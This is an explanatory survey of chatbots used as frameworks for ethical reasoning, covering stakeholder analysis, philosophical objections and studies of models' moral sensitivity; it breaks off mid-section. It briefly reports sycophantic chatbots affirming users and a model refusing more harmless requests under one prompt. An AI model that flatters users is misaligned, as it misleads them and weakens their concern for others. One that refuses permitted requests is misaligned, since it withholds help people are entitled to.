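# Large language models as a structured framework for ethical reasoning about stakeholders and consequences

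## What it means to use a chatbot as a framework for ethical reasoning

A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from text and produces text in response to a prompt. A chatbot is an LLM that people use in conversation. People now bring moral dilemmas to chatbots, such as whether to report a colleague or whether to take a better job in a city where their partner does not want to live. Some ask only for an answer. Others ask the chatbot to lay out who is affected, what may happen to them, and the reasons for each option. This second group uses the chatbot as an ethical framework, which is a fixed series of steps for analysing a dilemma before deciding what to do.

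A stakeholder is any person or group that a decision may affect, whether or not they take part in it. A consideration is a single fact, interest, duty or consequence that counts for or against an option. Weighing considerations, as distinct from listing them, means deciding how much each counts against the others. A verdict is the final judgement about what to do. It is an open question whether people reason better with a chatbot's help than in unaided deliberation, which is ethical reasoning by a person or group without an AI system. The chatbot may give them only generic structure, meaning headings and points that would fit many other cases equally well.

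### The steps of a framework

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University publishes a commonly used framework, *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, last revised in 2021. It has five steps. In the first, the user identifies the ethical issue by asking whether the decision could damage someone or benefit people unevenly, and whether more is at stake than law or efficiency. The second step is gathering facts. The user separates the known facts from the missing ones, names the individuals and groups with an important stake, considers whether some of their concerns matter more than others and why, and lists the options.

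The user then looks at the options through six "lenses", each a very short version of a tradition in moral philosophy. Under four of them, the best option is the one that best respects the rights of everyone with a stake (rights), gives people what they are due (justice), does the most good and the least harm (utilitarian), or serves the community as a whole (common good). The other two concern the sort of person the user wants to be (virtue) and the relationships and feelings of those involved (care ethics). In the fourth step, the user chooses an option and tests it by imagining what a respected acquaintance or a public audience would think of it. In the last step, after acting, the user reviews how the decision turned out.

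A request for "stakeholders and consequences" is fairly narrow by comparison. It covers a good part of fact-gathering and the utilitarian lens, but it can leave out whether someone has a right to hear the truth regardless of the consequences.

The Center admits that people disagree about what belongs under a lens, even about what counts as a harm, and that different lenses can favour different options. The framework contains no procedure for resolving either difficulty. Kwan, McLean and Raicu, in *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"*, write that it is "not an ethics algorithm" and that the user has to balance conflicting considerations. They add that the user can repeat steps, since applying a lens may reveal a new stakeholder and require more facts.

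Kwan and colleagues also report that people who repeatedly use the framework build up ethical "muscles", though they give no measurements. If they are right, a user who hands the steps to a chatbot may get less practice. The feared result is a loss of skill in moral judgement, called moral deskilling.

### Verdicts, considerations and questions

How much of the ethical reasoning users do themselves depends on what the chatbot does. It may give only a verdict, which the user then accepts or rejects. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports experiments on this use, in which the advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with a reason. Such influence can bypass the user's reasoning altogether.

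A chatbot can also supply moral considerations and leave the user to weigh them. The philosophers Lara and Deckers proposed an artificial moral assistant that would work roughly like this, giving users the considerations they need to reach their own informed decision. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) approves of this aim but objects that Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow.

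The chatbot can also ask questions, leaving the user to find the considerations as well as weigh them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes several such systems. One prompts investors to reflect while they make a decision. Another asks annotators, the people who label data for researchers, about their reasoning and leaves them to draw their own conclusions.

In practice the last two uses often go together. A thinking partner is a chatbot told to raise questions and considerations without recommending a verdict. Rahman and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this role in an experiment with 200 American adults. They instructed the models not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. A comparison group read a fixed set of AI-generated considerations and could not reply to it. A chatbot that withholds a verdict is still not neutral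 because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, it selects which considerations to raise, how to frame them and how much attention to give each one.

### What a list can do for moral behaviour

The psychologist James Rest argued in 1983 that moral behaviour depends on at least four components, and that a deficiency in any one can cause moral failure. Bebeau (2008), who worked with Rest, defines them in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally. It includes reading other people's reactions, seeing what courses of action are open, and tracing the chain of consequences each would have for the parties. Moral judgement is the decision about which course is most justifiable. Moral motivation means putting moral values ahead of competing values such as income or the protection of one's organisation.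 Moral character consists of the persistence, courage and practical skill needed to carry out the decision.

A list of stakeholders and consequences closely matches the definition of sensitivity. It also provides material for judgement, but does not make the judgement. It offers very little for motivation and character. A manager may know exactly whom a faulty product will hurt and still prefer the bonus, or lack the courage to object in the meeting.

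Even with ethical sensitivity, a chatbot's help is limited. Bebeau describes a test in which dental students hear short recorded dramas, with ethical issues embedded in ordinary conversations between dentist and patient. The student takes over the dentist's part and responds. Scorers ignore the quality of the solution and look only at whether the student recognised the issues. Somebody who types a dilemma into a chatbot already knows they have one. The chatbot can show them a party they overlooked, but it can't help with a problem they never noticed, because they won't ask about it.

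Researchers have also measured the components and found them largely separate. In a dissertation that Bebeau cites, Di You compared the scores of 120 dental students on tests of all four and found correlations between .004 and .26, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Bebeau also examined dentists whom a licensing board had disciplined. Eight of them had provided specialist care below the specialist's standard, and all eight had acceptable scores for sensitivity but low scores for judgement. The group is small, but it illustrates how someone can see the issues in a case and still judge badly.

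Better judgement would not guarantee better conduct either. Pappas and Berne (2026), in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, report that measures of moral judgement have explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variation in observed moral behaviour. So a chatbot that improved its users' sensitivity would help with one of the four components, and any effect on their actions would need separate evidence.

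### A worked example

The gap between listing and weighing is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a company knows that one of its products has a defect and must choose between disclosing it and staying silent. A manager lists three groups of stakeholders and scores each option for each group, with positive numbers for benefits and negative numbers for harms.

| | Disclose | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
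| Customers | +8 | −8 |
| Employees | −3 | +1 |
| Shareholders | −6 | +3 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **−1** | **−4** |
| **Total, shareholders count double** | **−7** | **−1** |
| Future buyers | +4 | −4 |
| **Total, shareholders count double, future buyers included** | **−3** | **−5** |

With equal weights, disclosure scores −1 and silence −4, so disclosure wins. A director might object that the company owes more to its shareholders than to anyone else, and that they should count double. Disclosure then scores −7 and silence −1, so silence wins, although no fact about the case has changed. But the list omits future buyers, who would gain from disclosure and lose from silence. Adding them brings disclosure to −3 and silence to −5, so disclosure wins again.

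A framework, or a chatbot used as one, can help with the last of these moves by completing the list of groups, but it does not set their weights, which still matter when the list is complete. If shareholders have weight *w* and every other group has weight 1, then with three groups disclosure totals 5 − 6*w* and silence totals −7 + 3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 4/3, and silence wins above that. Adding future buyers changes the totals to 9 − 6*w* and −11 + 3*w*, which raises the break-even point to 20/9, or about 2.2. This changes the verdict for anyone who sets the weight between those two figures, but not for a director who counts shareholders two and a half times.

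The scores are themselves judgements. The +3 for shareholders under silence assumes that the defect stays secret. If the manager thinks a journalist will probably find out, −5 may be the better figure, and silence then scores much worse even if shareholders count double and future buyers are left off the list (−17 against −7). How the manager divides up the list also affects the weights. Suppose the manager enters pension funds and private investors on separate lines and gives each the shareholders' scores of −6 and +3. The totals are then the same as if shareholders counted double, but the manager hasn't had to justify the extra weight.

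Adding up the scores is also a choice, and it allows a large enough gain for shareholders to outweigh an injury to customers. Someone who thinks customers have a right to know about the defect can accept every score in the table and still reject the method.

The Markkula Center once tried similar arithmetic in a mobile app, which Kolowich (2014) describes in *But Is That Ethical?*. The user listed the stakeholders, rated an option for utility, rights, justice, virtue and the common good, and gave each of the five a weight. The app then returned a number from 1 to 100. The weights applied to kinds of good rather than groups of people, but the user set them explicitly. Miriam Schulman, the Center's assistant director at the time, told Kolowich that the point was to get people to deliberate in a slightly more organised way. A chatbot can do the listing, rating and weighting itself. It usually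 does so in prose, where giving more space to one consideration can weight it more heavily without stating a number.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who test whether chatbots help people reason have measured several outcomes. The four that matter most here are breadth (the number of distinct perspectives or considerations a person takes into account, whatever their quality), the quality of the person's argument, their verdict, and their confidence. Studies often report differences between groups as an effect size (*d*), which is the difference between two group averages divided by a standard deviation. A *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Using a chatbot can have a large effect on one of the four outcomes and no effect on another.

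Breadth is the easiest to count. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, a pilot study that also used a product-defect dilemma, Choi (2026) counts the categories of perspective in each answer and warns that a higher count does not mean better reasoning. In the invented case, adding future buyers with equal weights moves the totals from −1 against −4 to +3 against −8, but disclosure has the higher total both times. A study of breadth would count the longer list as a success, even though a study of verdicts would find that it had no effect.

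Quality of argument is harder to define. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of discussion groups with and without an AI teammate, measures how far speakers support their claims with reasons or qualifications. This is a modest standard, since a speaker can give a reason for every claim without comparing the reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which scores models' answers rather than people's, includes a stricter criterion. An answer must explain how competing considerations weigh against each other, so that they are "not simply listed without integration".

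The same paper has a good example of how small the difference is between mentioning a consideration and assessing it. A student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. One answer, by the model GPT-5.4, met the criterion of considering the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. It failed the criterion of honestly assessing whether a small dormitory room is a humane place for a large, active dog, a failure that counting the considerations it raised would have missed.

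Verdicts are a poor guide to the reasoning behind them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticizes tests of LLMs on these grounds, because they tend to check whether a model predicts people's verdicts and treat that as evidence of sound reasoning. The same criticism applies to how we judge people's reasoning. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a parent who must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommends the family time because being present matters. Another recommends it because refusing the promotion now keeps the parent free for a bigger offer later. A parent who values family above career has reason to trust only the first adviser, even though both give the same advice.

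Park and colleagues gave 121 people eight such dilemmas, each with three AI advisers to choose from. Participants most often chose the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. It received 40 percent of choices, more than the adviser that reasoned from the same values and recommended what they favoured. Judging advice only by whether people agree with the verdict would miss what many of these participants were looking for.

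A chatbot can make people more confident in their judgment of a conflict while drawing less attention to the other person involved. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed whatever the user had done. These people ended up about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, but participants rated these replies about 9 percent higher in quality.

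## Philosophical arguments for and against the practice

Philosophers who favour machine advice hope for a tool that shows people where they fall short of their own standards, which is nearly the opposite of a sycophantic chatbot. The two designs they discuss most predate ChatGPT.

### An advisor that applies the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that software could help people act on their own values. People often fail to do so, they say, because they miss relevant facts, let prejudice override principles they sincerely hold, or are too weak-willed to act even when they judge correctly. For example, somebody who cares about the environment may want to recycle a cup but throw it in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents end up. Software can process far more information than a person can, and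 emotion doesn't distort its calculations, so advice that starts from the user's values should bring the user's choices closer to them. It should also respect the user's autonomy, since the values and the final decision remain the user's.

The advisor's user would state some values, or answer questions from which the software would derive a set of rules. The software would then collect the facts relevant to those rules, estimate the consequences of each option, and rank the options by how well they comply with the rules. The user would decide whether to follow the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer judges for everyone, whereas the advisor's recommendations depend on the user's values, as in "if you care about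 animals, eat at this restaurant". Experts would also set some limits in advance, so that the advisor never recommended killing or stealing.

Some of the advice will seem absurd to users, and Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit. If the advisor tells a utilitarian to give away half of her income, she might settle on a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Either way, she has moved towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

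The argument works well for the cup, where the user's value is settled and the software supplies a missing fact. But many dilemmas involve conflicting values. A person deciding whether to report a colleague may have all the facts and still feel torn between loyalty and honesty, and the software can't rank the options until somebody tells it how much each value counts. Giubilini and Savulescu would let the user set these weights or let the software infer them from earlier answers. But a user who could set them would already have done most of the weighing, and earlier answers may be a poor guide to a new case. The argument therefore supports using software to supply facts much better than it supports using software to weigh values.

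Researchers could test this argument by asking people to rank their values, then giving them decisions in which an important fact is hard to find. If the argument is right, people advised by a language model should choose in line with their own ranking more often than people without that advice. The advantage should shrink when everyone has the same facts and the difficulty lies in a conflict of values.

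### An assistant that questions the user

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that the advisor's user is too passive. The user chooses some values and then only accepts or refuses the advice, without needing to understand how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, the user might decide no better than before. Lara and Deckers also doubt that the advisor would lead people to question their values, because people rarely change them anyway and have even less reason to when they get advice from a machine they consider reliable.

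In the design Lara and Deckers prefer, the user first proposes an answer and defends it. The assistant checks the factual premises against the evidence, asks what the important words mean, and looks for contradictions and invalid inferences. Typical questions include "Is this your last reason?" and "What do you mean with this word?" The assistant also compares the answer with the main positions in ethical theory and points out where the answer departs from common sense. Sensors would let it warn a user who was too tired or hungry to think clearly. The user makes the final decision, and the assistant then advises on how to carry it out.

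Lara and Deckers want an assistant with no bias towards any ethical theory, but one of their examples shows how hard that is. If a user defends one action because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person whatever the consequences, they write that the assistant should prompt the user for a higher criterion that makes the two coherent. Many philosophers deny that such a criterion exists and see nothing incoherent in holding both principles. To them, this question pushes the user towards theories with a single master principle while looking like a neutral check on logic. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than they would a human partner, which they consider an advantage. If they are right, a loaded question from the assistant will do more harm than the same question from a human partner.

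A current chatbot can resemble either the advisor or the Socratic assistant, depending on its instructions. If a user pastes in a dilemma and asks for stakeholders and consequences, the chatbot works roughly like the advisor, analysing the dilemma and leaving the user to accept or reject the result. But it doesn't work from the user's stated values, which is the advisor's most attractive feature. The user hasn't stated any, so which considerations the chatbot raises depends on the model's training. The user also hasn't proposed an answer for a Socratic assistant to question. A chatbot instructed to act as a thinking partner comes much closer to Lara and Deckers's Socratic design, particularly if the user answers first.

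Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave models several such roles and discussed six moral scenarios with them. The Socratic role was better at drawing out reflection in existential dilemmas, but a "virtue exemplar" did best overall, and a "Guardian Angel" did best in bioethical crises, where emotional support mattered. So even if Lara and Deckers are right about what an assistant is for, constant questioning may not suit every case.

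### Moral deskilling

The most prominent objection comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) argues that virtues such as courage and compassion require moral skill, which people acquire only through repeated practice. If automated weapons take over decisions about the use of force, soldiers lose that practice and may lose the skill and the virtues with it. Vallor adds that moral skills are valuable in themselves, as a craftsman's skills are, but far more so, and that a machine that always chose correctly would not make up for their loss. Vallor has since extended the argument to anyone for whom automated reasoning "crowds out" chances to practise moral and political reasoning, according to *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, an essay in the magazine *Comment*.

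Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, compares moral deskilling to flying. Pilots leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot but handle takeoff and landing themselves, because those are the skills they most need to keep. People do the reverse when they handle everyday honesty on their own and bring only their hardest dilemmas to a chatbot.

The weakest premise is that using a chatbot deprives people of practice in ethical reasoning. Vallor accepts that this depends on how people use a technology and calls it an empirical question, noting that computers freed many office workers from filing so they could do more demanding work. A person who would otherwise have put off thinking about a dilemma, or flipped a coin, loses no practice by asking a chatbot.

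A defender can also point out that checklists and textbooks carry the same risk. The Markkula Center's framework supplies ready-made steps, a casebook supplies whole analyses, and teachers use both to build moral skill. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to aids in general, but a weaker defence of chatbots. Someone using a checklist still has to work out who is affected, while a chatbot supplies the names, which makes it more like a textbook that prints the answer beside every exercise.

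The better reply is that answering questions exercises the skill. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning that it is raining. A friend can tell you, which they call deference, or point at the window so that you see for yourself, which they call inspiration. Deference can give someone a correct moral belief, but people have to reach moral understanding on their own, and they need it to handle unfamiliar cases. Landes and colleagues conclude that the Socratic design is the most promising, but they warn that asking questions is not enough. Asking a diner whether she is *sure* she wants the steak effectively tells her not to order it. Even a flat statement can make her think if she treats it as something to argue with. A language model used as a thinking partner could fail in the same way as the steak question if users read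 its questions as hints at the right answer.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor and argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individuals' character. Applied to chatbots, this argument would direct attention to cases like a hospital ethics committee that stops meeting because each member can get an analysis alone. Tests of individual users would not detect that loss.

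Landes and colleagues ask what users can do once the tool is gone, which suggests a test for individuals. Researchers could have one group read chatbot analyses of dilemmas for several months, a second answer a chatbot's questions about them, and a third work unaided. Everyone would then analyse new dilemmas without help. Vallor's argument implies that the readers will do worse than the unaided group, while Lara and Deckers's implies that the people who answered questions will do better. Researchers would also need to test everyone at the start to distinguish people who got worse from those who only failed to improve. Landes and colleagues expect that people who use an advisor that gives no reasons will at least fail to improve, and fear that they will get worse.

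A single session cannot settle whether using language models for ethical reasoning causes deskilling. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, treats even long-term studies as too slow for technologies this new. It proposes to examine the theory behind deskilling philosophically and to test its empirical claims with social psychology experiments.

### Reasons that change from case to case

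Particularists have a different complaint, which would apply even to someone who used a chatbot only once. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a reason for something in one case can be a reason against it in another. His first examples come from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour when the point is to protest against the law. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons behave differently. Being considerate normally makes an act better, but nobody has a reason to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow.

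If the same consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another, a fixed list that marks each consideration as "for" or "against" will sometimes mislead. For example, a generic analysis would probably list loyalty to a colleague as a reason not to report misconduct. But if the colleague is a junior employee who was pressured into the misconduct by a manager and wants it to come out, loyalty is a reason to report it.

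Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that allow them to count. Having promised is a reason to act, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to count as one. A chatbot that lists "you promised" and "nobody forced you" as two points in favour has counted one reason twice.

The most important limit on the argument comes from Dancy, who accepts that experience of other cases can show people what to look for. Someone can reason that loyalty mattered last time and so might matter now, but would be mistaken to conclude that it must. The objection therefore does not rule out using a list of questions, such as whether anybody has made a promise.

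Generalists would keep more of such a framework than particularists would. W. D. Ross held that some basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, count in every case, although another duty can outweigh any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as apparently a generalist about these duties and a particularist about what a person should do overall. On Ross's view, a list of basic duties is reliable, but weighing them against each other still takes judgement.

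Before chatbots were common, Lara and Deckers imagined a man on a beach who finds unknown animals that look like mussels. They argued that a computer would advise him to treat the animals as mussels because it relies on parameters that people specify in advance. Unlike a fixed list, an LLM can respond to any detail the user types in, including ways the animals differ from mussels. But the user has to supply those details, and if Dancy is right, no general rule identifies which ones are safe to omit.

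A good experiment would use pairs of cases that differ in a single fact, where that fact changes whether a consideration counts for or against an action, as it does for the junior colleague. Particularists should expect people with a standard list to miss this change more often than people with no list. If the reply about LLMs is correct, an analysis that an LLM writes for the particular case should remove most of that disadvantage.

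### Values without a common scale

Even if a list of pros and cons is complete and correctly sorted, adding up the considerations requires a common unit, which some values may not have. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The standard argument that they exist can be illustrated by someone with a better job offer in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. After careful thought, this person finds neither option better than the other. If the options were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year should make taking the job the better choice, but it may well not. In that case, the options were not equal and neither was better. No pair of scores can represent this comparison, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

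A table that gives a job 14 points and a relationship 13 would suggest a precision that the values lack. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor has the same problem whenever a user holds several values, because it has to rank options by how well they comply with those values overall.

One reply is that the person may not know which option is better. Someone who is very unsure wouldn't change their mind for £500 either, so their hesitation doesn't prove that the options lack a common scale. This is a reasonable answer to the philosophical argument, but the table is still flawed because it hides both ignorance and incommensurability.

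A more practical reply is to use ranges of weights. In the product-defect example, with three groups on the list, disclosure scores highest whenever shareholders' weight is below 4/3. A manager who thinks any weight from 1 to 1.3 is defensible doesn't have to pick one, but a manager who would accept anything from 1 to 2 should conclude that the scores don't settle the matter. This only helps people who can name some limits, and those who think injuries and profits can't be compared on a common scale will refuse to. They still have to choose, though, and unaided deliberation won't give them a common scale either.

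Part of the objection that scores create false precision is easy to test. Two groups could receive the same considerations, one in words and the other with scores and a total. If the objection is right, the group given scores should be more confident in its verdicts, and more of its members should switch when a trivial bonus changes which option has the higher total.

### Duties, rights and character

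Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes alone. Asking for stakeholders and consequences uses their vocabulary, so critics can object that it favours their conclusions. A table of stakeholders will bias its users towards consequentialist verdicts, without giving them an argument for consequentialism, if three things are true: the table records what happens to each party, some duties and rights and most questions of character can't be recorded that way, and people give more weight to what they see in front of them.

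A woman might promise her dying father that she will burn his letters unread. After he dies, she is curious about them, and nobody would find out if she read them. A list of living stakeholders would show that reading them benefits her slightly and harms no one. The list would omit the promise and the question of what sort of daughter would break it.

Some designers have wanted to emphasize consequences. Lara and Deckers mention an earlier proposal by Seville and Field for an online assistant that would have people reconsider their values in light of consequentialist considerations and consistency. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would instead give expected utility the weight it has in each user's moral view, relying on it alone only for a strict utilitarian.

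The natural reply is to add headings for rights, duties and character, as the Markkula Center's app did. The analysis then includes the promise, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh a promise worth seven points. Someone who regards the promise as binding needs a rule that, before scoring begins, excludes any option that would break it. Giubilini and Savulescu's ban on advice to kill or steal works this way, although experts rather than the user choose the ban. A chatbot user could get a similar effect by first asking which options would break a promise or violate a right, and then asking about consequences. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a design built around two Kantian rules: treat people as ends in themselves, and follow only rules that could apply to everyone.

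A list of stakeholders can also help people identify their duties, since duties are usually owed to somebody. If the woman puts her father on the list and asks what she owes him, she will think first of the promise. People overlook duties mainly when they ask only what will happen to each party.

The premise about attention needs evidence most. Researchers could give people cases in which the best outcome requires breaking a promise, and randomly assign them headings for stakeholders and consequences, headings for duties and rights, or no headings. If the charge is correct, the group with the consequence headings will approve of breaking the promise more often than the group with none, and will mention the promise less when explaining their verdicts. If the duty headings shift verdicts just as far in the other direction, any set of headings influences its users' verdicts, and adding more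 won't make the analysis neutral.

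## Whether models find the people, facts and consequences that matter

Most of the philosophical objections concern what people do with a list of considerations, but a more basic worry is that the list may be bad. If a chatbot leaves out the person a decision will hurt most, a user who relies on it could reason worse than they would have alone. Researchers have studied what models include by giving them dilemmas, with no user involved, and checking the answers.

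### Prompting for stakeholders and uncertainty

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested a prompt that comes close to an everyday request for stakeholders and consequences. It asks the model to write five sections in the first person:

1. the protagonist, with their role and what they know
2. the stakeholders, and what is at stake for each
3. the consequences of each available action for each stakeholder, at least two steps ahead
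4. what remains uncertain about those consequences
5. a decision, with the reasons for preferring it

They ran the prompt on four models, using 100 everyday dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a public collection. They compared the results with the same models' answers to an ordinary instruction to think step by step, and measured two kinds of failure. In "stakeholder collapse", an answer names at most one party with a stake in the outcome. In "uncertainty suppression", an answer commits to an action without any hedge or stated unknown.

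With the ordinary instruction, stakeholder collapse occurred in 15 to 31 percent of answers, depending on the model, and uncertainty suppression in 50 to 72 percent. The five-section prompt reduced stakeholder collapse to about 1 percent or less for every model. Uncertainty suppression fell below 1 percent for GPT-5.4 nano but stayed between 20 and 25 percent for the two Claude models.

| Model | Fall in stakeholder collapse with five sections (points) | Fall in uncertainty suppression with five sections (points) | Collapse with "detailed" prompt | Suppression with "detailed" prompt |
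|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30 | 72 | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 29 | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 44 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 37 | 1% | 4% |

The last two columns show results for a third prompt, with instructions to reason in detail, explore every relevant perspective and express uncertainty before committing. It had no sections and didn't mention stakeholders, yet nearly eliminated both failures. The Claude models showed less uncertainty suppression with this prompt than with the five-section one. A user who just asks for a thorough answer will therefore get most of the benefit, at least on these two measures.

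The five sections still produced longer lists of people. On three of the four models, an answer with the five sections would name more parties than a "detailed" answer about 90 to 95 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Models seem to list more because the prompt explicitly asks them to. When Cooper and Velásquez deleted the stakeholder section from the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named fewer stakeholders, and when they deleted the uncertainty section, it stated far fewer uncertainties. Deleting the protagonist or the final decision changed neither count.

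Whether a longer list of stakeholders improves an analysis depends on who is on it. In one dilemma, a council is deciding whether to close two blocks of a street to cars. A list of only shopkeepers and pedestrians would leave out disabled visitors who need to reach the kerb and emergency crews whose routes would change, and either group could alter the plan. In another of the dilemmas, a crucial member of a project manager's team falls seriously ill. The ordinary answer names only the team member, while the five-section answer names six parties, including a "leadership sponsor" whose business credibility is at stake. The sponsor adds as much to the count as the sick employee does, even though a sponsor like that would fit almost any office dilemma.

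The stakeholder count is best treated as a minimum standard, because an answer that names only one party has almost certainly missed somebody. The count is also rough, since language models did all the counting and the two main judges agreed on the exact number for only 56 percent of the answers.

A little evidence suggests that the five sections change more than the count. Cooper and Velásquez gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten forum posts where other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The model accepted the writer's framing of the conflict in five posts with the ordinary instruction and in none with the five sections. Ten posts is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because sycophantic replies tend to mention the other person less, and the prompt requires the model to mention them. The prompt also made one model, GPT-5.4 nano, refuse 24 percent of harmless requests that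 resembled unsafe ones, up from 14 percent, so some users with an awkward but innocent dilemma would get no analysis.

In a further experiment, three instances of a model played the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party, and a moderator model combined their demands into one proposal. All three accepted it in 95 percent of the debates that reached a vote, whereas debate alone had produced full agreement in only 6 percent. A user could learn something from the objections, but much less from the agreement, because a model playing a patient may accept a compromise that the patient would refuse. Cooper and Velásquez themselves warn that the agreement doesn't amount to the stakeholders' consent. The rare refusals are probably more informative, because they came from roles whose interests the proposal damaged, such as a future pedestrian in a case about self-driving cars.

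### Cases that don't point to what matters

A model can name the right people more easily when the case description already points to them. *Discerning What Matters* argues that most published test cases do this. Their writers leave out details that don't matter, choose verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that tell the reader what is wrong, and end with a forced choice. The writer has then already made many of the judgments that moral sensitivity requires.

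The paper reports two experiments, one with this help and one without it. In the first, 22 lay people and six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responded to 12 published cases. Their five tasks were to list the morally relevant features, give each a weight, explain why it matters, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which means judges would prefer its list about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task.

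For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished set of everyday narratives, removed morally loaded language, and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying relevant features. Judges would prefer Claude's list only about 41 percent of the time. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. The other three models and the philosophers did about as well as the lay people.

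These differences are modest, and the comparison favored the human responses. Each case in the first experiment had four to six lay responses, and the researchers entered only the best one. They did the same in the second experiment, and also chose the best of three philosophers' responses. The models therefore lost to a good lay answer, which doesn't show that they would lose to a typical one. The philosophers' result is also ambiguous, because the judges were lay people who may not reward what philosophers are good at.

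The reversal also does not show that noise was the cause, because the experiments differed in other ways. The second set of cases was new as well as noisy, whereas the published cases may have been in the models' training data. Most of the judges lived in North America for the first experiment and in the United Kingdom for the second. All six models are also now several generations old.

Still, the distinction between the two kinds of case matters a great deal for people who bring their own dilemmas to a chatbot, because they write the description themselves. They select the details and often choose a loaded verb ("my colleague *stole* the idea"). The model can then easily list what the user already considers important, but the description doesn't help it find what the user has overlooked or left out. A model could make up for some of this by asking for missing facts. Four of the six models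 did this better than the lay people on the published cases, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on the noisy ones.

### Irrelevant details and the model's choice

People also tell chatbots things that have no bearing on the dilemma, such as how their day has gone. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant material changes a model's moral choices. They took the idea from psychology experiments in which people were more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They placed 60 distractors before unrelated dilemmas. The distractors were short texts and pictures with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, such as a passage about a picnic or a foul smell.

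In cases where one option is clearly right, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, less likely to choose the action that follows a basic moral rule. The probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral and pleasant passages lowered it too. Across the models, the difference between unpleasant and neutral passages was never much more than 10 points, so much of Llama's drop came simply from adding text.

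GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, was much steadier. After an unpleasant passage, it made somewhat worse choices in the clear cases, but its judgements of other people's behaviour did not change significantly for either one-line situations or long forum posts. Qwen3 4B, another small model, became over 20 points more likely to call other people's actions wrong.

This evidence is about the models' choices, which can change even if the considerations they would list stay the same. In the main test, the models had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, without listing anything first. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Shaw and colleagues let a model reason first, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who asks for an analysis before a verdict. But a model could also bring the distractor into its analysis. After a passage about an untidy roommate, Qwen3 4B reasoned that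 the user might be in a bad mood and considered how that would affect their decision in an unrelated dilemma. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two of them.

### Stable lists and complete lists

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about noise than *Discerning What Matters* does, although most of them worked on both papers. They wanted a test that doesn't need human judges, who are expensive, or model judges, which may lack the ability being tested. So they test for invariance. If irrelevant material is added to a case, a model with good moral sensitivity should list the same relevant features as before, and researchers can check this without deciding which features are correct.

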